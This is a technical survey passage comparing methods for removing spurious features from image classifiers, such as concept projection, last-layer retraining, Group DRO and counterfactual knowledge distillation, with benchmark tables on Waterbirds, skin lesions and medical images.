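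The table gives accuracy in percent for three networks. In this table, R-ClArC requires both conditions. The ISIC2019 columns cover clean pictures and a test set with a reflection added to every picture. The corrections on ISIC2019 targeted reflections, plasters, and pen marks on the skin.

| Network and correction | FunnyBirds, clean | FunnyBirds, green box | ISIC2019, clean | ISIC2019, reflection |
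|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, none | 98.8 | 12.1 | 83.3 | 50.1 |
| ResNet-18, P-ClArC | 40.1 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 45.1 |
| ResNet-18, R-ClArC | 97.6 | 97.0 | 83.0 | 50.3 |
| VGG-16, none | 98.8 | 27.3 | 79.5 | 20.1 |
| VGG-16, P-ClArC | 59.9 | 0.0 | 63.8 | 56.8 |
| VGG-16, R-ClArC | 98.8 | 27.3 | 79.2 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, none | 99.4 | 6.1 | 85.3 | 57.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0, P-ClArC | 91.6 | 3.0 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
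| EfficientNet-B0, R-ClArC | 99.4 | 6.1 | 84.4 | 63.0 |

After P-ClArC, the ResNet-18 classified every bird as class 0. Its 100% accuracy on green-box pictures therefore does not show that the method worked, because all of those pictures are class 0. Its accuracy on clean pictures was only 40.1%. The VGG-16 classified every bird as class 1, so its accuracy on clean pictures was 59.9%.

R-ClArC avoids this damage. With the ResNet-18 on FunnyBirds, it also repairs the fault almost completely. With the other two networks, it preserves clean accuracy but does not change accuracy on green-box pictures. On the pictures with added reflections, it raises accuracy by 0.2 to 7.3 points. Using only the class condition works better on these pictures, giving accuracies of 59.5% for the ResNet-18, 47.7% for the VGG-16 and 65.7% for EfficientNet-B0, although EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy then falls to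 78.6%.

R-ClArC's advantage over P-ClArC on clean pictures was largest when there were many features to remove. In a second FunnyBirds experiment, ten background objects appeared only with one of ten bird classes. Removing all ten directions with P-ClArC cut the ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6%, while R-ClArC kept it at 93.3%.

Bareeva and colleagues point out that the detector can miss a feature and the projection can still harm valid concepts in the pictures it alters. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) addresses the second problem with a projection that removes one concept while protecting information about the task. In one demonstration, it removed smiles from CelebA faces while preserving glasses, although the two were strongly correlated in the sample. The demonstration applied the projection directly to pixels, so it doesn't show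 how well the projection would repair a deep network.

### Switching off neurons

Pruning a neuron is the simplest projection. If $v$ is 1 for a single neuron and 0 for all others, and $z$ is zero, the formula sets that neuron to zero. The engineer needs a neuron that responds only to the spurious feature, but doesn't need a CAV.

Few neurons respond to only one feature. Le and colleagues pruned the neurons that focused most purely on the coloured patch, but this barely helped. To find these neurons, they needed outlines of the patch in 50 training images. Retraining the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group raised accuracy for malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to 51% without pruning, and to 56% after pruning.

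PruSC, a more thorough pruning method, worked much better. It keeps the trained weights fixed and learns which of them to switch off throughout the network. It removed 48% of the network and raised worst-group accuracy on the skin pictures to 73%. The average share of a neuron's focus that fell on the patch dropped from 0.40 to 0.18. But removing so much of the network loses much of the appeal of semantic debugging, because it is hard to identify what the removed part was doing.

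*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reports the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and MetaShift among the methods it compared. Strengthening the edit helped only up to a point, after which worst-group accuracy started to fall because a different group became the least accurate.

### Muting sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might separate the patch from the lesion where single neurons mix them. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues tested this in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained an SAE on the representation just before the last layer. Using a small set of pictures labelled 1 if they contained the spurious feature and 0 if not, they computed the correlation between each SAE feature's activation and the label. They set the 1% of features with the highest correlations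 to zero, rebuilt the representation with the SAE, and passed it to the unchanged last layer.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on skin pictures from ISIC and on Waterbirds. The labelled pictures were split equally between the four groups. For comparison, Ahsan and colleagues retrained the last layer on the same number of labelled pictures.

| Task and network | No correction | SAE, 100 labels | Last layer retrained, 100 labels | SAE, 800 labels | Last layer retrained, 800 labels |
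|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 74.8 | 73.0 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.1 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 50.3 | 57.0 |

With few labels, muting SAE features works better than retraining the last layer in three of the four cases. On skin lesions with the ResNet-50, muting more than doubles worst-group accuracy, while retraining the last layer on 100 pictures makes the network worse. Muting needs few labels because it uses them only to rank existing features, not to determine new weights, so more labels help little when the ranking is already clear. AlexNet, a much older network, has worst-group accuracy well below the ResNet-50's even after the correction.

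The ResNet-50 results hardly changed when all the labelled pictures came from a single class. With just 50 labels, worst-group accuracy was 74.3% on skin lesions and 81.8% on Waterbirds. This makes sense because, as with CAVs, comparing pictures within one class separates the spurious feature from the class.

The test sets had only 100 pictures per group, so differences of a few points mean little. Ahsan and colleagues found that accuracy stayed about the same whether they muted a few percent of the features or 70%. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the choice of features matters little. They don't report the obvious control of muting the same number of features at random.

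### Removing the background from CLIP

CLIP offers another way to choose features, because it can match them to words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, describe an image's representation as a short list of named concepts. An SAE has to learn its feature directions, but SpLiCE takes them from CLIP's representations of words. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) writes the method as a search for the list of concept strengths $c$ that minimises

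$$\lVert a - D c \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |c_i|,$$

where each column of $D$ represents one word and the second term keeps the list short. To remove the land background from a Waterbirds classifier, the engineer deletes the influence of concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest".

Chen and colleagues compared SpLiCE with their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which can also change features in earlier layers. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's final representation and sorted the training images by background. For each background, they found the CLT features that contributed most to the classifier's predictions. They assumed that features important on both backgrounds described the birds, and they set features important on only one background to their average values.

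| Correction | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| SAE | 99% | 53% |
| BatchTopK SAE, a variant | 97% | 56% |
| SpLiCE | 97% | 60% |
| CLT | 95% | 71% |

The CLT gives the largest improvement in accuracy for waterbirds on land, 23 points, but lowers accuracy for landbirds on land by 3 points. Chen and colleagues report only these two of the four groups, following SpLiCE's example. These two results could mean that the correction removed the influence of the background, or only that it made the classifier more likely to answer "waterbird". Accuracy for landbirds on water would distinguish the two explanations, since it should rise under the first and fall under the second.

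Sorting by background could also cause the method to remove features of the birds themselves. In the training set, most birds on water are waterbirds, and hardly any birds on land are. A feature for gulls could therefore seem important only on water, and the method would remove it along with the features for waves. The result for waterbirds on land suggests that the method kept enough bird features, but an engineer could reduce the risk by comparing backgrounds within one class.

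Other methods for correcting CLIP choose the background features differently. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits CLIP's representation into 50 concepts and compares them with text descriptions to find the background ones. Removing these improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) works on the attention heads, which CLTs leave out. It splits each head's weights into simpler components and removes those related to the background. This improved both overall and worst-group accuracy more than an earlier method that removes whole heads did.

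*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) removes SAE features that are more active on average when the spurious feature is present, and varies how large the difference must be for a feature to be removed. One of its settings is chosen to maximize accuracy in the worst-performing group while allowing accuracy in other groups to fall by up to 4%.

Some networks are poor test cases for such repairs. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) was going to include measurements of feature removal on Waterbirds with DINOv2, SigLIP and another vision transformer. The models didn't seem to have learned the link between bird and background, so the measurements were mostly noise and the study dropped them.

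## Retraining the network, and how the corrections compare

P-ClArC can stop the background from influencing the score, but the network may still classify a gull as a landbird because its later layers keep the weights they learned when water was available as a cue. Retraining can change those weights, but ordinary retraining on the original images would teach the network the same shortcut again. The methods below therefore change either what the training rewards or which examples the network learns from.

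### Penalising sensitivity to a direction

*Right Reason ClArC* (RR-ClArC) starts, like P-ClArC, from a concept activation vector (CAV) $v$ for the spurious feature. In 2024, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety*, proposed fine-tuning the network with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a h(a) \cdot v\big)^2.$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, $a$ is the image's representation, and $h$ is the part of the network that turns $a$ into a score. The expression in brackets is the sensitivity from the section on CAVs, which measures how much the score changes when the representation moves slightly along $v$. Squaring it penalizes sensitivity in either direction, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

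The made-up classifier scores "waterbird" as 3 × water + feet − 2. Its sensitivity to water, with $v = (1, 0)$, is 3, so the penalty is 9$\lambda$. Training can remove the penalty by lowering the weight for water to 0, but it must then raise the weight for feet to keep classifying the birds correctly. If the score becomes 4 × feet − 2, for example, a gull with a feet value of 1 scores 2 both at sea and on land. P-ClArC gave the same gull −1 in both places.

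The layers that produce $a$ have to stay frozen during fine-tuning. Otherwise the network could move the spurious feature to a different direction, where the penalty would no longer apply.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on three networks and four datasets. They brightened hand X-rays of one class, hid a message in the least significant bits of skin pictures, and added a timestamp to some ImageNet photographs. In CelebA, they used an existing correlation between shirt collars and non-blond hair. The table gives the ResNet-18's accuracy in percent, first on clean test images and then on images with the spurious feature.

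| Correction | Hand X-rays, brightness | Skin lesions, hidden message | ImageNet, timestamp | CelebA, collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1 / 46.3 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 96.8 / 58.3 |
| P-ClArC | 75.0 / 70.7 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 96.5 / 64.4 |
| A-ClArC | 74.8 / 57.4 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 96.1 / 62.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 71.1 / 74.2 | 78.5 / 71.2 | 66.5 / 64.0 | 95.8 / 75.3 |

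RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the spurious feature in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and dataset, and tied with P-ClArC for the highest in the other. Dreyer and colleagues write that it did this without significantly hurting accuracy on clean images. That slightly overstates the result, because clean accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points in four combinations.

An older method penalises the gradient on pixels that someone has marked as irrelevant. It helped with timestamps and collars, but on the brightened X-rays it raised the ResNet-18's accuracy only from 46.3% to 47.9%. Brightening affects the whole picture, so there is no specific region to mark, but a CAV can still represent the brightening.

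RR-ClArC can also correct only one class. When Dreyer and colleagues penalised the timestamp direction only for "tench", a fish, the network still recognised digital clocks and scoreboards, which need similar features, as well as before. P-ClArC and A-ClArC made it worse at recognising them.

The result depends heavily on the CAV. To find the true direction, the researchers added a spurious feature to images and recorded how their representations moved. In a VGG-16, CAVs from the covariance formula had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average movement, while those from linear classifiers stayed below 0.6. Corrections that used the covariance CAVs also worked better.

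### Retraining the last layer on balanced groups

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* introduces *Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR). The engineer trains a network as usual, freezes everything before the last layer, and fits a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. On this set, a classifier that used only the background would be right half the time, so the new layer gives less weight to background features and more to bird features. DFR needs no CAV, and it needs group labels only for the small set.

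Le and colleagues used this method to raise accuracy for waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 92.6%. Their results on skin lesions, where they used 60 images per group, are harder to interpret.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, coloured patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, coloured patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy on malignant lesions rose a lot, so the correction succeeded by the usual measure. But a network that did not use the patch should be about equally accurate with and without it. After retraining, accuracy was 13 points higher for malignant lesions with a patch than for those without, and 18 points higher for benign ones. One possible reason is that the patches on benign lesions are real, while Le and colleagues pasted patches into the pictures of malignant lesions. The new last layer may have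 learned to distinguish real patches from pasted ones, which would be another shortcut.

Le and colleagues looked for remaining reliance on spurious features in the new last layer's weights and in heatmaps. The layer gave a weight of zero to 96% of the neurons on skin lesions and 65% on Waterbirds. It dropped many neurons that responded only to the patch but kept some that responded to both lesion and patch. Heatmaps for some pictures still highlighted the patch, although less strongly than the lesion. The researchers acknowledge that the heatmaps may be inaccurate, so the accuracy gaps are probably the better evidence.

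DFR also can't recover information that the encoder has lost. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They retrain a classifier on features selected from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### Training for the worst group

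*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Group DRO) is the usual baseline for all these methods. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, while Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\ell$ for the loss on one image. Suppose the average losses on Waterbirds are 0.05 for landbirds on land, 0.4 for landbirds on water, 0.9 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for waterbirds on water. The ordinary average is about 0.08, and waterbirds on land contribute only an eighth of it because they are so rare. Group DRO's loss is 0.9, so the training concentrates on them. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at once and gradually increases the weight of those with high losses.

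Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO fails if the network can memorise its training images, because the loss is then almost zero in every group and minimising the worst group's loss changes little. They therefore combined Group DRO with a strong penalty on large weights, or stopped training early, and worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points on two image tasks and one language task. They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size, because networks tend to generalise worse on small groups. In Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

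Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, and someone must already know which spurious feature defines the groups.

### Adding images that break the correlation

*Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD) avoids both requirements by asking an expert about generated images. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes the practical problem that led to it. Toxicologists counting egg follicles in rat ovaries have to distinguish "primordial" follicles, which have a single ring of granulosa cells, from "growing" ones, which have more. A network did this accurately on test images, but its heatmaps did not highlight the cell layers or indicate what it used instead.

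Counterfactual images showed that a classifier was relying on size to identify "growing" follicles. When the researchers generated versions of primordial follicles that the classifier would call "growing", the follicles got bigger without gaining any cells. A heatmap can't easily show this because size isn't located in any particular part of the picture.

CFKD turns such images into training data:

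1. For each image, an image generator makes a changed version that the classifier assigns to the other class.
2. A "teacher", normally an expert, decides whether the object really belongs to the new class.
3. If it doesn't, the changed image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The engineer retrains the classifier and repeats the process if necessary.

For a gull at sea, the generator might replace the water with grass. The expert would say that the bird is still a waterbird, and the training set would gain a waterbird on land, the kind of image that Waterbirds lacks. If the generator turned the gull into a woodpecker, the expert would accept the change. The 2023 version also added accepted images, with the new label, but later versions discard them because they mostly enlarge groups that are already big.

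Bender and colleagues kept changing the image until the classifier was 80% confident in the new class. If they had stopped as soon as the classifier's answer flipped, adding the image to the training data would hardly have moved the decision boundary. Going much further would have weakened the connection to the original picture.

*Feedback accuracy* is used to choose between versions of the classifier without group labels. It is the share of changed validation images that the teacher accepts. If an expert acting as the teacher accepts 60 of 200 images before retraining and 170 of 200 afterwards, feedback accuracy rises from 30% to 85%. Because the same teacher supplies the training labels and the score, the score won't reveal the teacher's mistakes.

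CFKD can work even when a minority group has no examples, whereas DFR and Group DRO cannot. It takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, because the generator has to produce images for many pairs of classes. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) improved the image generator and reported that CFKD outperformed the alternatives on five datasets.

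### Removing concepts and retraining

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), an expert can reject a named concept directly. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) shows why deleting that concept is often not enough. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, and a model that depended on the deleted concept may have learned little else.

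Their method, CBDebug, uses the rejected concepts to label the training images. If the expert rejects "beach" and "forest", the model's scores for these concepts show roughly how much beach or forest is in each picture. CBDebug then makes a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels, so that background and class no longer go together. A small classifier learns to estimate the probability $\eta$ that a given pair of concept scores and class label comes from the shuffled copy, and each training image gets the weight

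$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}.$$

Combinations that are rare in the real data but common after shuffling get large weights. With perfect background labels, each combination's weight would equal its expected share after shuffling divided by its actual share. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, but their expected share is 23.2% × 74.1% = 17.2%, so their weight would be about 15. The table compares these ideal weights with the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one user's feedback.

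| Group | Ideal weight | CBDebug's average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 0.6 |

CBDebug ranks the groups correctly without group labels but only partly corrects the imbalance, so it also alters low-weight images by mixing in pictures of rejected concepts. For example, it might add a patch of bamboo to an image of a waterbird on water and keep the image's label.

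Six computer science students picked the concepts to reject in two kinds of CBM. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts, represented as image patches, while the post-hoc CBM uses 10 to 30 text concepts scored by CLIP. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Correction | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
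| Removal only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Removal and reweighting | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly but seriously harmed the post-hoc CBM, which had few other concepts to use. Ordinary retraining let the model use the same shortcut through other concepts. After the students removed concepts such as "beach" and "lake", the retrained model's most important concepts for waterbirds included "water". After CBDebug, the top five were all parts or shapes of birds.

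The post-hoc CBM's results on Waterbirds have a standard deviation of 16 points, so they don't show whether altering the images helps or hurts. Students agreed on only about half of the text concepts to reject, compared with 98% of the image patches on Waterbirds. Even the best post-hoc CBM in the table has a lower worst-group accuracy than the 72.9% that the ordinary ResNet-50 in the first section reached without correction, so an engineer who could use either would do better to start from the ordinary network.

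Enouen and Galhotra also used a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to reject the concepts. On CelebA, the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but its average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

### Correcting concept values in medical images

In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) build a CBM on top of an existing medical classifier and then retrain only its last layer. They use a linear map from the classifier's representation to the space of BioMedCLIP, a CLIP-style medical model, so they can score concepts such as "ascites" (fluid in the abdomen).

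When the CBM misclassifies an image, the method ranks the concepts by the size of their gradient for the correct class. It sets the top concept to 0 and then to 1, tries all four combinations of the top two, and continues in this way until the CBM classifies the image correctly. The changed concept values, paired with the correct class, become a new training example, so the method doesn't need an image generator.

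| Test | Classifier before adding concepts | CBM | CBM after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic ultrasound, similar images: accuracy | 89.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Mayo Clinic ultrasound, different images: accuracy | 73.0% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| CheXpert chest X-rays: accuracy | 53.7% | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| CheXpert chest X-rays: AUROC | 82.1% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

AUROC is another name for AUC, the ranking score from the section on naming features. In the CheXpert rows, the comparison classifier is a new linear layer on the original network's features.

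The gains from retraining are small. On the second ultrasound test, which has 644 images, the 1.3-point gain is about eight more correct answers. On the first, adding the concept layer lowered accuracy by four points, and retraining did not recover them.

Thapa and colleagues say that the retraining penalises reliance on spurious features, but they don't report accuracy by group, which could confirm this. The algorithm also doesn't distinguish spurious concepts from valid ones. If changing a correctly predicted "ascites" from 1 to 0 produces the right answer, that false value goes into the training data. Because the last layer is linear, its gradient is the same for every image, so the method tries the same concepts first for every error with the same correct class. An expert could filter out the harmful changes, but the automatic part of the method looks more like a general way to adjust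 the last layer than a way to repair a particular bug.

### Five corrections on the same networks

Most of these studies used different networks, datasets and amounts of supervision, so it is hard to tell from their results which method is best. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a direct comparison of DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD. They focused on a situation common in medicine, with few images and hardly any exceptions to the shortcut.

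They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each of nine dataset versions. Eight come from four tasks described in the first section, whose spurious features are background brightness (Squares), the opacity of a watermark on CelebA faces (Smiling), a person's gender (Blond) and the hospital's colour cast in tissue images that may show breast cancer (Camelyon17). Each task has a symmetric version, with groups of 49%, 1%, 1% and 49%, and an asymmetric one, with groups of 25%, 25%, 49% and 1%. The ninth is the follicle dataset, which they did not modify.

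Apart from the follicles, each version had 1,000 images for training and validation, so a minority group had ten images, eight for training and two for validation. The test sets were much larger. The table gives average group accuracy in percent. Every method had the true group labels except CFKD, which doesn't use them. The last row is the plain mean of the nine results.

| Dataset | None | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
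|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
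| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD has the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine and the second highest on two. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, it didn't help, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The generated tissue images looked plausible to them, but only a pathologist could have judged whether the changes made sense.

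CFKD's lead is smaller on worst-group accuracy, where it comes first on four of the nine. On the symmetric version of Camelyon17, for instance, it reached only 45.9% on the worst group, compared with 68.7% for RR-ClArC and 62.6% for P-ClArC. A hospital that wanted to avoid very poor results for any group would have reason to choose one of those two.

P-ClArC also did better here than its results in the previous section would suggest. One likely reason is that Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the later layers after the projection, which let the network adapt to the missing feature.

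### Why the last layer was not the obstacle

The choice of fine-tuning images explains why DFR did poorly here after working so well on Waterbirds. For every dataset except the follicles, Delzer and Bender gave it 32 images, eight from each group, taken from the network's own training set. In most cases, the network had memorised the exceptions and already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and fine-tuning hardly changed the weights. The original recommendation for DFR is to use images that the network hasn't seen. Delzer and Bender knew this, but they wanted every method to work with the same data.

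On the follicles, DFR had 372 images, of which the network initially classified only 81.6% correctly. DFR raised average group accuracy by ten points, to within about a point of CFKD. The test set has only about 150 images, so the difference between the two methods means little.

Delzer and Bender's version of CFKD started from the same network as DFR and, like DFR, changed only the last layer. It reached 94.5% on the symmetric Squares, where DFR reached 52.1%. The encoder must therefore already have represented the square's brightness well enough, and DFR lacked new images. This counts against another explanation Delzer and Bender suggest for DFR's failure on Squares, which is that earlier layers may represent a simple feature like brightness better, so retraining the last layer may not be enough.

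Group DRO had a similar disadvantage. Engineers normally use it to train a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that had already fitted its training images.

### How far to trust CFKD's lead

Delzer and Bender replaced CFKD's human expert with an *oracle model*, a second network they had trained for the same task on a version of the dataset with groups of equal size. CFKD therefore benefited indirectly from balanced data that the other methods did not have. Bender and colleagues had warned in 2023 that an oracle is unsuitable for real use, because an engineer who had such data should train the classifier on it directly. They used one to make large experiments affordable and repeatable, and reported that human feedback gave comparable results in one of their experiments.

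Using an oracle isn't unfair in itself, because the other methods also had ideal supervision from true group labels. But the oracle supplied far more supervision, since it judged four generated images for every original. The comparison shows how well CFKD can work with a reliable and tireless expert. A network trained directly on the oracle's data would have been a useful extra baseline.

The study isn't independent either, despite being called a reproducibility study in its title. Bender is the first author of both earlier CFKD papers, and Delzer co-wrote the 2025 one, which used the same five sources of images. Delzer and Bender searched extensively for the best settings for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, but mostly used the default settings for CFKD. This may not have put CFKD at a disadvantage, because its developers had already tried it on these kinds of images.

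The tiny validation sets probably mattered more. With two images in a minority group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. Someone who tries hundreds of settings will find some that get both images right by luck. On the asymmetric version of Blond, P-ClArC scored best on the validation set with a projection after the first layer, though projecting after the sixth would have given the best test accuracy. RR-ClArC has even more settings, including a $\lambda$ that Delzer and Bender varied from 0.1 to 10 million, and small changes to them sometimes had drastic effects. CFKD avoided this problem because it used feedback accuracy to choose between versions.

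The study used one network per dataset and did not repeat the experiments with other random seeds, so gaps of a few points between methods could easily be chance. CFKD's gains of 43 points on Squares and 27 and 28 points on the two versions of Smiling are too large to be chance. It is unknown whether these gains would hold for a network first trained on millions of other images, or how CFKD compares with R-ClArC or with muting sparse autoencoder features, neither of which the study included.

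CFKD also needed the most computation, because it involves training an image generator and then producing thousands of images. P-ClArC's fine-tuning usually took one or two minutes. Group DRO needed several hundred passes through the data, sometimes more than a thousand, but never took longer than two hours on these small datasets.

### When the group labels come from SpRAy

In practice, group labels rarely exist. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiments with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters heatmaps. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions, failing on both versions of Blond, the asymmetric version of Smiling and the symmetric version of Camelyon17.

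The next table gives the share of images in each SpRAy group whose group label was correct. Each of the two classes is split into images without and with the spurious feature, and the minority groups are in bold.

| Dataset | Class A, without | Class A, with | Class B, without | Class B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100% | **100%** | **81.8%** | 99.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.8% | **100%** |
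| Smiling, symmetric | 99.1% | **20.0%** | **58.3%** | 99.4% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 71.3% | 64.5% | 99.8% | **81.8%** |
| Follicles | 87.3% | **76.1%** | **63.4%** | 96.5% |

The 20% figure is for the group of people who aren't smiling in pictures with a strong watermark. SpRAy put 30 images in this group, and only six belonged there. That is still much better than random selection, since only 2% of the pictures in this class have a strong watermark. But a correction that treats all 30 as examples of the group learns mostly from images that don't belong in it.

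These labels were also the best that Delzer and Bender could get with a lot of effort. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps, after trying many settings. They knew what the spurious feature was and could check the result against the true labels. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could do as well.

Average group accuracy with SpRAy's labels was as follows. CFKD's results are unchanged because it uses no group labels.

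| Dataset | None | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 90.4 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 59.6 | 54.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 68.8 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 76.1 |

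Most results were worse than with the true labels, and RR-ClArC left the follicle classifier less accurate than before. P-ClArC improved average group accuracy on all five, despite the poor labels.

The Squares rows also show roughly how noisy the whole comparison is. SpRAy's labels for these images were almost perfect, so the results should have stayed about the same, but RR-ClArC gained 7 points on the symmetric version and P-ClArC lost 9 on the asymmetric one.

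Some of the groupings counted as SpRAy's failures may have reflected real shortcuts. On the symmetric version of Camelyon17, it grouped tissue images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and happened to appear in only one class. On Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. The networks could have learned these shortcuts in addition to the intended one, but Delzer and Bender had no labels for black bars or background colours, so they could not check.

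## How much annotation debugging saves

Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to avoid labelling images by group, but it performed poorly with complex features and very small minority groups. Debugging can require several kinds of annotation, so whether other methods save people more work depends on which kinds one counts.

Every classifier learns from *class labels*, such as "waterbird". *Concept labels* record named properties, such as webbed feet. Some correction methods use *group labels* for training, and the engineer needs them afterwards to check the accuracy of each group. Experts may also assess things other than the original images, for instance by judging whether a feature is a legitimate clue or whether a generated picture still shows a waterbird.

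Annotation tasks vary widely in the time and skill they require. At five seconds per label, labelling the backgrounds of all 4,795 Waterbirds training images would take less than seven hours, while labelling the 116 concepts that CB-SLICE used would take more than 750. Anyone can spot a ruler in a skin image, but recognising an irregular streak takes a dermatologist.

| Method | Concept labels | Group labels for the correction | Human judgments |
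|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | None | Every training image | None |
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | None | A small set, balanced across groups | None |
| P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | None | Images of one class, with and without the spurious feature | None |
| Muting sparse autoencoder (SAE) features | None | 50 to 100 images in the best cases | None |
| SpuFix | None | None | 45 seconds per class to inspect features |
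| CB-SLICE (finds errors only) | Every concept, from people or from CLIP | None | Reading each slice's keywords |
| CBDebug | None in its tests | None | Choosing which of 10 to 200 concepts to reject |
| CFKD | None | None | One per generated image |

The table leaves out class labels and the group labels used for checking, because every method needs both. Bender and colleagues object that users of methods like DFR have no clear way to get group labels. They add that the groups get smaller as the number of spurious features grows. With two classes and three yes-or-no features, for example, there are 16 groups, and some may have no images.

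### Different work instead of less

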